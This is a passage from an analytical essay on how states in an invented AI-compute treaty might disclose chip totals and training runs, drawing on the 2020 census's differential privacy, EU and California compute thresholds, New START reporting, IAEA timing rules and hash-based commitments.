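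The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm adds noise to counts for the nation, then for states, counties and smaller areas down to city blocks, and adjusts the results so that they add up and none is negative. The final setting for the data used to draw voting districts was ρ = 2.63, which the Bureau converted to an ε of about 18 with δ set at 10^−10. In the worst case, the odds that a claim about one person is true could then change by a factor of about 80 million, although Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ values gives a very incomplete picture. That privacy loss covers a huge number of published counts, whereas a chip treaty needs only one. Even so, the census is evidence that the method can run at scale, but not that a government will accept an ε as strict as 1.

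The Bureau also left some figures exact. The most important were the state populations, because they decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Abowd and colleagues say that this means an infinite privacy loss for those figures, and that people are protected only by being added together. A chip total subject to a cap is similar, since legal consequences depend on whether it exceeds the cap. But a US state's population combines hundreds of thousands of people or more, each counting for one, so publishing it exactly reveals very little about anyone. State A's total combines only 14 holders, and the largest has 40 percent of it, so publishing it exactly would reveal more about them.

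Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that using differential privacy on census data was illegal because it made the data inaccurate. *Census TopDown* (2022), which studied the effect on voting districts, mostly with reconstructed data for Texas, called the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". Desfontaines concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures, but adds that the errors had also become visible and so impossible to ignore.

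On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise from all new statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The two bureaus must use rounding, grouping or ranges instead, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The 2020 results stay as published.

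Data users objected to the ban too. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) that it will leave Americans with less privacy, less usable data or both, especially in rural areas, and reports that even critics of the 2020 noise are worried. The effects are still in dispute. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) cites notes from an August conference where officials confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets, but Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports from the same session that the Bureau is not discontinuing any data products.

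APDU also says that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. That may well be true of a census, which publishes millions of small counts. Readers add these counts together in ways nobody planned, and the independent errors partly cancel. But a chip declaration is one number that readers compare with one limit, and a band with an edge at the limit always shows which side of the limit the number is on.

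The census dispute matters to a treaty mostly because of trust. The Census Bureau had published its method, had no incentive to skew a count and answered to domestic courts, yet its use of noise lost political support within six years. Under a treaty, State B would have to trust noise added by a rival. The June order applies only to two statistical agencies, so it wouldn't stop American negotiators from proposing chip declarations with added noise, but they would be asking other governments to accept a method that their own Commerce Department has ruled out for its statistics.

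## Reporting only whether a limit was crossed

Instead of adding noise to its total of 4.0 million H100-equivalents, State A could declare only that the total is at or below 5 million. This threshold statement gives State B 0.58 bits of information, less than the band or the noisy total. Unlike noise, it puts an honest state on the wrong side of the cap only if the state has miscounted its chips.

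Some answers reveal much more than the average. Suppose State B thinks there is a 2 percent chance that anyone in State C will carry out a run above 10^27 FLOP this year. If State C reports one, State B gains 5.6 bits of information and learns that a small country has an operator able to do it.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A statement that a state is under the cap doesn't show how close it is to the cap or how fast its compute is growing. Suppose State A has 4.0 million H100-equivalents at one yearly statement and adds 100,000 a month. It passes the cap after ten months, and State B finds out two months later. If State A had reported exact figures, 2.8 million one year and 4.0 million the next, State B could have predicted the breach.

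State B may need that time, because if it takes a year to buy and install more chips of its own, it needs a warning long before the cap is crossed. A second limit at 4.5 million would not help, because State A would pass both limits between two yearly statements. At that rate of growth, a warning limit is sure to work only at 3.8 million or lower, a level State A has already passed.

State A would also give the same answer about its training runs after one run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP as after four runs of 5 × 10^27 FLOP each, about the most its largest operator could do in a year. The four runs use 18 times as much compute in total.

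How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a compute limit should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Under a notice rule of this kind, a "yes" brings in inspectors, who can then find out how large the run is. Under a cap on chips, a "yes" would bring in inspectors only after the state had already broken the cap.

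Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so a limit mainly affects the richest developers. They judge the other available measures worse overall.

A report of "no" doesn't mean nobody has built a dangerous model. The Institute's article describes a small drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Large models are also getting harder to judge by their compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about a fifth of one model's training compute for the later stage that greatly improved its reasoning.

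### Limits already in law

The European Union and California already use compute limits, though their rules bind developers rather than states. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will do so, which may happen before training ends.

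In addition to notice that a model crossed the limit, the European Commission asks for the amount of compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. The estimate may be off by as much as 30 percent, so if a developer reports 2.3 × 10^25, the actual amount could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though it crossed the limit, and the Commission considers how far over the limit the model is when judging that argument.

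Developers submit these notices on a platform meant to keep them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the Commission can now fine developers who break them.

California's limit is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The law doesn't require a compute figure, so the report works much like a threshold statement. By publishing the report, a developer suggests that its model is over the limit.

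That signal is weak, though. Developers may include the details in a longer document about the model, and they may publish similar documents for smaller models. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024. It would have required quarterly notices of training runs above 10^26 operations and of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networks, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months, and officials would then have sent follow-up questions. The cluster limit equals 100,000 H100-equivalents, so it could have covered ten of State A's 40 sites.

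The proposal also required companies with nothing to report to say so every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A regulator could then tell a "no" from a missing report.

In November 2024 the rule was still a proposal and not binding. When President Trump took office, he revoked the executive order behind it and called for a review of everything done under that order. According to the Institute's article, the rule's fate is uncertain.

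### What counts as one run

A limit on each run gives developers a reason to split their runs. Suppose an operator in State A trains a model with 7 × 10^26 FLOP, then continues training from the saved weights twice, using the same amount each time. The model has taken 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the treaty's limit of 10^27, but State A could report that no single run exceeded the limit.

Existing laws deal with this by adding up the compute that goes into one model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training as part of the same model. California counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes.

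Training compute is harder to total when one developer builds on another's model. Suppose State A's largest operator trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and releases the weights publicly. State C's middle operator downloads them and trains the model further with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^27. Erben and colleagues would have the second developer give notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the 10^27 limit. But State A had to report only that the first run was below the limit, so State C's operator may not know how much compute to add to its own.

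One alternative is a separate, lower limit for further training of someone else's model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have treated a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30 percent of the bill's main limit. Under such a rule, a developer that fine-tunes another's model needs to know only its own compute. But at the same percentage, the invented treaty's lower limit would be 3 × 10^26, and State C's operator could finish its model without giving notice.

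Exemptions for minor work also raise the effective limit. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave techniques that together use less than 20 percent of a run's compute out of the total, unless a regulator asks about them. A run of 1.24 × 10^27 could then count as just under 10^27.

Developers could also spread a run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that violators would do this if a treaty banned large runs, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each could complete 10^27 FLOP in under ten months at 40 percent of peak speed. Each site would have done only 5 × 10^25, so separate statements that each site stayed under the limit would be true but would miss the combined run. State A would have to make one statement for the whole country, and someone would have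 to trace which jobs belonged together.

Tracing is difficult when developers rent chips. Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could split its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The Institute's article mentions proposals to also monitor compute use below the limit, to catch developers who split their work to avoid reporting. Banks similarly watch for customers who split their deposits to avoid reporting.

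A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting all the training in a country over a year, since splitting a run doesn't change the total. But such a limit would also restrict harmless work. Fifteen unrelated runs of 7 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed a yearly limit of 10^28, though none of the models would be above 10^27. The yearly total is a better measure of how much AI development a country is doing, but the total for each model is a better guide to how capable that model might be.

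### Several limits, and repeated questions

If a treaty sets several limits on the same quantity, a state's yes-or-no answers show which band the quantity falls in. With limits of 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, three answers would place a state's largest run in one of four bands. Lawmakers like such tiers because they can put stricter duties on larger models. The Institute's article describes an American bill that would have required developers to register models above a lower limit and get a permit for models above a higher one.

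A report that a limit for a particular subject was crossed reveals what kind of model is being trained. The executive order that Trump revoked set a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general limit. State C's smallest operator could do that many operations in under five hours at 40 percent of peak speed, so a notice would reveal almost nothing about State C's capacity. But State B would learn that someone in State C was training a biological model, which State C might want to hide much more than its capacity.

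A bigger danger arises if State B can choose the limit. Suppose it already knows that State A has between 2.5 and 5 million H100-equivalents, and it keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range:

| Is the total at or below... | State A's answer | What State B then knows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 million? | No | 3.75 to 5 million |
| 4.375 million? | Yes | 3.75 to 4.375 million |
| 4.063 million? | Yes | 3.75 to 4.063 million |
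| 3.906 million? | No | 3.906 to 4.063 million |
| 3.984 million? | No | 3.984 to 4.063 million |

After five questions, State B knows the total to within 1 percent. If State A can count its own chips only to within 6 percent, three questions are enough for State B to know the total as precisely as State A does.

State A could refuse to answer, but refusing one question after answering an almost identical one would hint at the answer. A treaty should therefore fix the limits in advance, apply them to every state on the same date, and allow changes only by joint decision. A state that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection, which would check a statement already made rather than produce a new one.

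### How quickly a limit goes out of date

The parties will still have to change their limits from time to time, and the EU's experience suggests they may have to do so soon. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, and that the final version, published within months, raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained that its earlier examples had included models that academic and non-profit groups trained only for research.

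The higher limit of 10^25 dates from 2023. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute limit among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the limit.

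It is hard to forecast how many models will exceed a limit. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, Erben and colleagues' projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. They recommended raising the limit to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a limit that only the largest run reaches today would be a quarter to a fifth of the size of next year's largest run.

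Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The Institute's article cites research suggesting that, for language models, improved methods are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, slightly slower than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite. A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous ability would therefore have to lower its limit over time, while a regulator that wants to study only the leading models would raise it.

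Lowering a limit makes states reveal more about their largest runs. Suppose State A's largest run took 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty raised its limit from 10^27 to 10^28, State A would still answer "no" and State B would learn nothing new. If the treaty lowered the limit to 5 × 10^26, State A would have to answer "yes", and State B could infer that the run was probably between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27. A treaty that lowers its limit as algorithms improve therefore works a little like State B's series of questions, only more slowly.

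Limits that adjust automatically would save some negotiation, but they need information that yes-or-no reports leave out. Erben and colleagues consider setting the limit at a tenth of the largest known run, and warn that leading developers might disclose selectively to move it. If every state reported only "yes" or "no", nobody would know the size of the largest run. The Institute's article discusses adjusting limits as algorithms improve, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but notes that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

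If nobody updates a limit, reports of whether it was crossed gradually stop being useful, as fixed bands do. A report of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would still be useful after ten years, whatever the limit was by then.

### What others can check against a figure

The main argument for reporting figures is that they make lying harder, especially when states report repeatedly. Suppose State A truthfully declares 4.0 million H100-equivalents, then buys another 1.3 million and ends the next year with 5.3 million. State B finds sales and import records for 1.2 million of the new chips. Added to the declared 4.0 million, these make 5.2 million, so State A would have to show that it had retired at least 200,000 chips to claim it was within the limit.

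Now suppose State A had declared only "at or below 5 million" in the first year, and State B's own estimate was 3.0 to 4.5 million. Adding 1.2 million gives 4.2 to 5.7 million, so a second declaration of "at or below 5 million" could still be true. State B might be suspicious, but it could not point to a contradiction.

A state that planned to cheat could understate its first figure, but it would then have to keep every later figure consistent with the first and with whatever State B knew about power use, sales and imports. With yes-or-no statements, it would only have to keep State B's estimate from rising clearly above 5 million.

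Figures for training runs are harder to check. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of compute with each other, and with energy use or cloud companies' records. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. That would catch only very large errors, and they concede that a developer could supply false inputs to both calculations. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check could also work when the only declaration is that a run stayed under the limit, but it would make honest developers with better methods look suspicious.

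Reporting a figure can also cause trouble for honest states. If State A declared 4.0 million chips and inspectors counted 4.2 million, State B might accuse it of hiding 200,000, when the two sides had only counted differently. "At or below 5 million" would be true under either count. A state far below the cap, most clearly State C, can make that statement safely even if its records are poor, and State B gains little from knowing more.

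The choice is harder for State A, which could reach the cap within a year. It could give the exact total to the secretariat, which would compare it with sales and power records and tell State B only whether State A was under the cap. The EU uses the first half of this arrangement, since developers give their figures to the Commission. But EU developers don't choose whether to trust the Commission, while State B would have to decide whether to trust the secretariat. If State B didn't, it would need an inspection or a mathematical proof that the hidden figure was under the cap.

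## How often to report, and how late

When State A declares that it has at most 5 million H100-equivalents, the declaration applies to the day it counted its chips. State B may receive it weeks later and then rely on it for months. So a treaty can also limit disclosure by having states report less often or with older figures. Infrequent or late reports hide a state's growth and plans, but they also give a violator more time before anyone notices.

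### How quickly a total goes out of date

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also finds that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which is nearly the same pace. If State A's stock grows that fast, after t months it will be

4.0 million × 2^(t/9)

A stock that doubles every nine months and starts at four-fifths of the cap passes the cap after 9 × log2(5/4) = 2.9 months, compared with ten months at the steady 100,000 a month assumed earlier. At that growth rate, a total that was exact six months ago understates the current stock by a factor of 2^(6/9), or 1.6.

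A breach can go unreported for at most the interval between reports plus the time each report takes to arrive. The table applies the nine-month doubling to five schedules. The third column assumes that a state passed the cap just after a count. The last column shows the highest exact total a state can declare without any chance of passing the cap before its next report arrives.

| Schedule | Longest delay | Stock by then, if the state had just passed 5 million | Highest safe declared total |
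|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks, two weeks late | 4 weeks | 5.4 million | 4.7 million |
| Monthly, one month late | 2 months | 5.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Quarterly, one month late | 4 months | 6.8 million | 3.7 million |
| Twice a year, one month late | 7 months | 8.6 million | 2.9 million |
| Yearly, one month late | 13 months | 13.6 million | 1.8 million |

State A has 4.0 million, so quarterly reports would be too slow and monthly ones just fast enough.

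Growth is not always this smooth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If State A had bought them all, its stock would have gone from 4.0 to 6.0 million H100-equivalents between two quarterly reports. More frequent counts would show such a jump only after it happened. A duty to announce large deliveries in advance, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could give warning.

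The pace of growth also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and finds some evidence, not yet statistically significant, that growth is still slowing. To keep growth between reports below 10 percent, a state would have to report every 38 days if its stock doubled every nine months, but every 19 days if the stock grew sixfold a year. A treaty could therefore tie the interval to recent chip sales instead of fixing it in months.

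If negotiators care most about AI agents, old totals are even less useful. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, State A could run 2.1 times as many agents as a six-month-old figure would suggest.

### What frequent reports reveal

Suppose State A adds 100,000 chips a month and in June also opens a site with 300,000 more. Its monthly reports would show the stock rising by 400,000 in June and 100,000 in every other month, so State B would learn when the site opened and how big it was. A yearly report would show only that the stock had grown by 1.5 million, which could have come from any mix of old and new sites.

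Frequent reports improve State B's knowledge of growth much more than its knowledge of the total. At the market's pace, State A's stock takes 23 days to grow by 6 percent, the size of the counting error used earlier, so reporting more often than that adds little to what State B knows about the total. Growth is easier to track because a constant counting error mostly cancels when one report is subtracted from the next. State B could know a monthly rise of 100,000 to within about 6,000.

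Frequent reports could show whether a rival's pressure was working. If State A's reported totals stopped rising two months after State B tightened its export rules, State B would have good reason to think the rules had worked. Yearly totals would make this effect harder to see.

Outsiders can already work out when some data centres in open economies were built or expanded. Epoch AI lists the data centre Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Monthly reports would reveal less new information about sites like this than about military ones.

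Reports of how compute is used can also show when a developer trains its models. Suppose State A's largest operator makes the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose. If it switched its 800,000-chip site, which holds half its compute, from serving customers to a new training run, the share of its compute used for research would rise by 50 percentage points in any fortnight that the run filled. If the share rose by 25 points in one fortnight and another 25 in the next, the run probably began halfway through the first. Other work fluctuates, so the date would be less exact in practice.

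### Which rules need notice of an event

Periodic reports suit a cap on chips because excess chips are usually still there when the report arrives, and the state can be made to give them up. They also suit a limit on the share of compute used for research, because that share is defined only over a period of time.

Quarterly reports work badly for a rule about large training runs. By the formula used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 36 days on State A's largest site at 40 percent of peak speed. It would take about 7 days on all of State A's chips, if their owners could link them. Either run could start and finish between two quarterly reports. The problem is getting worse as data centres grow. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single data centre doubles every seven months. If State A's largest site grew as fast, the 36-day run would take 11 days a year from now.

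Dismantling chips does not undo a run either, since the developer still has the model and can copy it. A rule meant to let other states react before a model exists must therefore require notice before the run starts, and early enough to be useful. If the secretariat needs 30 days to review a run but gets only two weeks' notice, a developer using every chip in State A could finish the run before the review ends.

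The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that they will. If the invented treaty let developers wait until two weeks after passing 10^27 FLOP, a run on State A's largest site would by then have reached 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run on all the largest operator's chips would have reached 1.8 × 10^27. The EU can tolerate late notice because most of the duties it imposes concern the finished model.

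Reporting after the fact suits a ban on runs above a limit. A violator would not announce a banned run in advance, and honest states have none to announce, so states can only declare at the end of each period that no such run took place. These declarations don't reveal future plans, but they can expose a violation only after it has happened.

The best time to give notice for a register may be before construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as a state decides to build it, and more detail during design and construction. The same rule for data centres would give State B much more warning than counting chips on arrival. It would also reveal the schedule of State A's expansion, including projects that State A might later cancel.

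### New START's schedule, and what survived it

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, combined scheduled reports with notices of events. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each side had to update its data within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. The update gave the total number of deployed warheads and the number on missiles at each base. Between updates, each side sent notices when missiles or launchers moved or changed status. The State Department considered the notices useful for checking the warhead cap, because a missile's warheads no longer count toward the cap once it goes into storage.

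The treaty also provided for slower reporting. Each year the two governments were supposed to agree on how many of the previous year's missile launches they would share flight data for. Data on a January launch could therefore take more than a year to reach the other side.

The public saw only a few totals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* describes one exchange that showed 1,515 American warheads and 1,474 Russian ones. The pandemic had stopped inspections in March 2020, but the two sides kept sending each other notices.

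In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, and it stopped sending data and notices. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own data update in March and its notices from June, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It still published its totals that May. It also kept notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises, because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required it to.

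By the end of 2024 the last Russian update was about 28 months old. The US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits that year, but could not determine whether it had stayed under 1,550 warheads throughout. Russia had been close to the cap at its last update and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department wrote that renewed reports and inspections would not have removed all the doubt but would have been "uniquely valuable".

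Chip counts would go out of date much faster than warhead counts. If chip stocks grew at the market's pace, a total that was 28 months old would be too low by a factor of 8.6, so State B could not use it to rule out even a very large breach.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States never answered a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

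The launch notices suggest that negotiators should put notice of large training runs in a separate agreement, so that it could outlast a dispute over the chip cap. This evidence is weak, because it shows only that one government kept sending launch notices in the first months after the suspension.

### Setting the interval by the danger

Nuclear inspectors choose an interval more systematically. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the state already has the factories, has tested the process and has built the rest of the weapon. Conversion times determine how quickly inspectors need to detect that material is missing.

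The closest equivalent for compute is the time a holder needs to complete a run above the treaty's limit, assuming its code and data are ready. The table uses 10^27 FLOP and 40 percent of peak speed.

| Holder | Time to complete the run | Nuclear material with a similar conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| State A, all chips | 7 days | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal (7 to 10 days) |
| State A, largest operator | 18 days | Plutonium oxide and similar compounds (1 to 3 weeks) |
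| State A, largest site | 36 days | Plutonium in used reactor fuel (1 to 3 months) |
| State C, largest operator | 96 days | Low-enriched uranium (3 to 12 months) |
| State C, middle operator | 482 days | None |

By this logic, inspectors would check State A's largest operator at least every two weeks or so and State C's largest every quarter, while a yearly check would be enough for the middle operator. The treaty would have to assign operators to a few broad groups, as the nuclear table does, because anyone could use the formula to work out an operator's chip count from an exact interval. An interval of 18 days, for example, would mean about 1.6 million chips.

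The intervals would also need frequent revision. Plutonium takes as long to convert as it did decades ago, but if State C's largest operator doubled its chips in nine months, its 96 days would become 48. More importantly, a state that diverts plutonium has to remove it from its declared place, so an inspector who finds it missing has found a violation, but a developer can carry out a banned run on declared chips without moving them. Checking at the right interval therefore helps only if the inspector examines what the chips were used for.

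The IAEA also distinguishes sudden diversion from slow diversion, in which a state removes small amounts over a long period. Inspectors use interim checks to detect sudden diversion and balance the accounts over a longer period to detect slow diversion. A chip treaty could likewise combine a quick yes-or-no check every few weeks with a full count once a year. The agency can do less checking at some facilities in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, and State C might earn a similar reduction.

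### Fixed dates, averages and delays

The timing of a notice reveals information, as when a state announces a band change immediately. To avoid this, every state could declare on the first of each month whether any run above 10^27 FLOP would begin that month, even if the answer was no. State B would learn the month but not the day. A developer that decided on 2 June to start such a run would have to wait until July, which would nearly double the time from decision to completion for a 36-day run.

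If chips are counted on a fixed date, a state can postpone deliveries until that date has passed. The secretariat could instead choose the date at random after each period ends, and states would report their totals for that day from their records. A state that briefly went over the cap would not know in advance whether the chosen date would expose it.

Averages hide when something happened within a period. In the earlier example, the 36-day run that takes half of the largest operator's compute would raise that operator's research share by 20 percentage points in a quarterly average and by 5 points in a yearly one. State B could estimate how much extra work the operator had done, but not when.

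The longer the averaging period, the more research a company can do in a burst. Under a 15 percent cap on research averaged over a year, State A's largest operator could use all its chips for research for 55 days, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and none for the rest of the year. Averaged over two weeks, the same cap allows only about two days at full use. Dean and Larsen want their disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel that carries real liability, such as companies' financial disclosures. If that meant quarterly filings, the cap would allow nearly 14 days at full use each quarter.

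If a state reported only its yearly average, it could exceed a cap on chips for part of the year without the report showing it, just as it could if it reported only the band it held for most of the year. The state would therefore again have to declare whether it had exceeded the cap at any time.

Delayed reporting can put an exact figure on record while hiding the current total. Suppose State A's stock is 4.0 million today, and State B thinks it grows between twofold and threefold a year. The table shows what State B could infer about today's total from exact figures of different ages.

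| Age of the figure | Total declared | State B's estimate of today's total |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| 6 months | 2.5 million | 3.6 to 4.4 million |
| 12 months | 1.6 million | 3.2 to 4.8 million |
| 18 months | 1.0 million | 2.8 to 5.2 million |

An exact total that is 18 months old hides today's stock almost as well as the band from 2.5 to 5 million. The old total can't show whether State A is under the cap now, so State A would also have to give a current yes or no. If it answered monthly, two weeks after each count, a breach would be reported within about six weeks. A state that had just passed 5 million and was growing at the market's pace would have 5.6 million by then. The treaty could require a commitment to the exact total on the day of the count, so that State A couldn't change it during the delay.

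This combination protects State A less as old totals accumulate. If past totals showed State B that the stock grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year, State B could use the figure from 18 months ago to estimate today's total at 3.7 to 4.2 million. A delay also does little to protect facts that rarely change, such as the location of a military site, and it does nothing to protect the total of a state whose stock has stopped growing.

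## How a coarse report can still be checked

If State A gives a yes-or-no answer about the cap today and its exact total 18 months later, State B needs to know that State A did not alter the total in between. State B can check this if State A hands over a commitment, a short string that fixes the figures without revealing them, on the day of the count. State A can later reveal as many of the underlying figures as the treaty requires.

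Philippe and colleagues designed their version, called an escrow, with North Korea in mind. American disarmament plans had called for North Korea to provide a full list of its nuclear sites and weapons at the outset. If the talks collapsed, the United States would keep what amounted to a list of targets. With the escrow, North Korea's diplomats could bring a 256-bit string to the first meeting and reveal the sites it represents one at a time.

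### Hashes, and why a bare hash can be guessed

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 binary digits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or recover a file from its hash unless they can guess the file's contents. If State A hands over the hash of its declaration, it can't substitute another declaration later, because State B would hash the new one and get a different string.

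But a chip count is easy to guess. If State A hashed only the figure 4,000,000, State B could hash every whole number from 0 to 5 million until it found the match, which would take a laptop a few seconds. State A therefore joins a long secret random number to the count before hashing. If the random number has 256 binary digits, State B would have to try up to 2^256 random numbers for each possible count, which no computer could do. When State A reveals the count, it also reveals the random number, and State B repeats the hash to check the count.

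In the escrow, the inspecting side supplies a second random number for the declaring side to include in its commitment. This proves that the declaring side made the commitment after receiving the number, so State A could not hand in last year's declaration as this year's.

### One leaf for each point on the map

With a single hash of the whole declaration, State A would have to reveal all of it or none of it. Philippe and colleagues avoid this with a Merkle tree. State A hashes each entry separately, and these hashes are the leaves of the tree. It then hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one string, the root, is left. It hands over only the root.

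To open an entry, the state reveals the entry, its random number and one neighbouring hash from each level. The reader uses these to recalculate the hashes up to the top of the tree and checks that the result matches the root. *Enhanced Security and Efficiency in Blockchain with Aggregated Zero-Knowledge Proof Mechanisms* (2024) gives the example of a tree with 2^16 (about 65,000) leaves, where opening one leaf takes 16 hashes.

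Philippe and colleagues give every place in North Korea its own leaf. They lay a grid over the map, 7 degrees of longitude by 6 of latitude, with a point at every minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree). That makes

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

or 420 columns and 360 rows. A column number takes 9 binary digits and so does a row number, so each point has an 18-digit key, and each digit says whether to go left or right at one fork of the tree. The key for column 420 and row 360 is 110100100101101000. They expect North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly every leaf would be a commitment to "nothing here". Those empty leaves need random numbers too. Otherwise a reader who received a neighbouring hash while opening one site would recognise it as the hash of an empty leaf.

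An entry can also have layers. In one example, a weapons store, the outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state could therefore admit that the store exists long before showing what is in it.

Suppose State A's territory spans 60 degrees of longitude and 25 of latitude. A grid of the same fineness has 3,600 × 1,500 = 5.4 million points, so the keys need 12 + 11 = 23 binary digits. The tree has about 8.4 million leaves, 40 of which describe sites, and an ordinary computer could build it in minutes. State B would start with only the root, from which it could not tell how many sites there are. Opening a site would take 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The outer layer might give the operator, the next layer the chip count, and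 the innermost layer the serial numbers and interconnects.

With the map, State A can prove that a particular place has no entry by opening one empty leaf. With a plain list, it would have to open every entry to prove this. The list would have a smaller tree, since 40 entries fit in 64 leaves, and opening one entry would take only 6 hashes.

### Proving that a hidden total is under 5 million

The map fixes the count at each site but doesn't show that the counts add up to less than the cap. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem, because they want to prove, without publishing anyone's balance, that they owe customers no more than they own. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reviews the available methods.

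The oldest method is a hash tree that carries sums. Each node holds a hash and the total of the leaves below it, so the root holds the grand total. But opening any leaf also reveals some of the other figures. Suppose four of State A's sites hold 800,000, 150,000, 90,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents. Opening the third would show that its neighbour holds 60,000 and that the first two hold 950,000 together. The root would also give State B the exact national total, which the treaty was meant to avoid disclosing.

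Later designs replace the visible sums with commitments that can be added while closed. A common kind has the form

C = g^x × h^r

where x is the chip count, r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public numbers. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, so that nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. Multiplying two commitments adds the counts inside them:

g^x1 × h^r1 × g^x2 × h^r2 = g^(x1 + x2) × h^(r1 + r2)

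If State A publishes 40 such commitments, State B can multiply them to get a commitment to the total, 4.0 million, without seeing that number. The list would reveal how many sites State A has unless State A padded it with commitments to zero. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy*, a 2021 paper on household bills, avoids the list by putting such commitments at the nodes of a tree, with the commitment to the total at the root.

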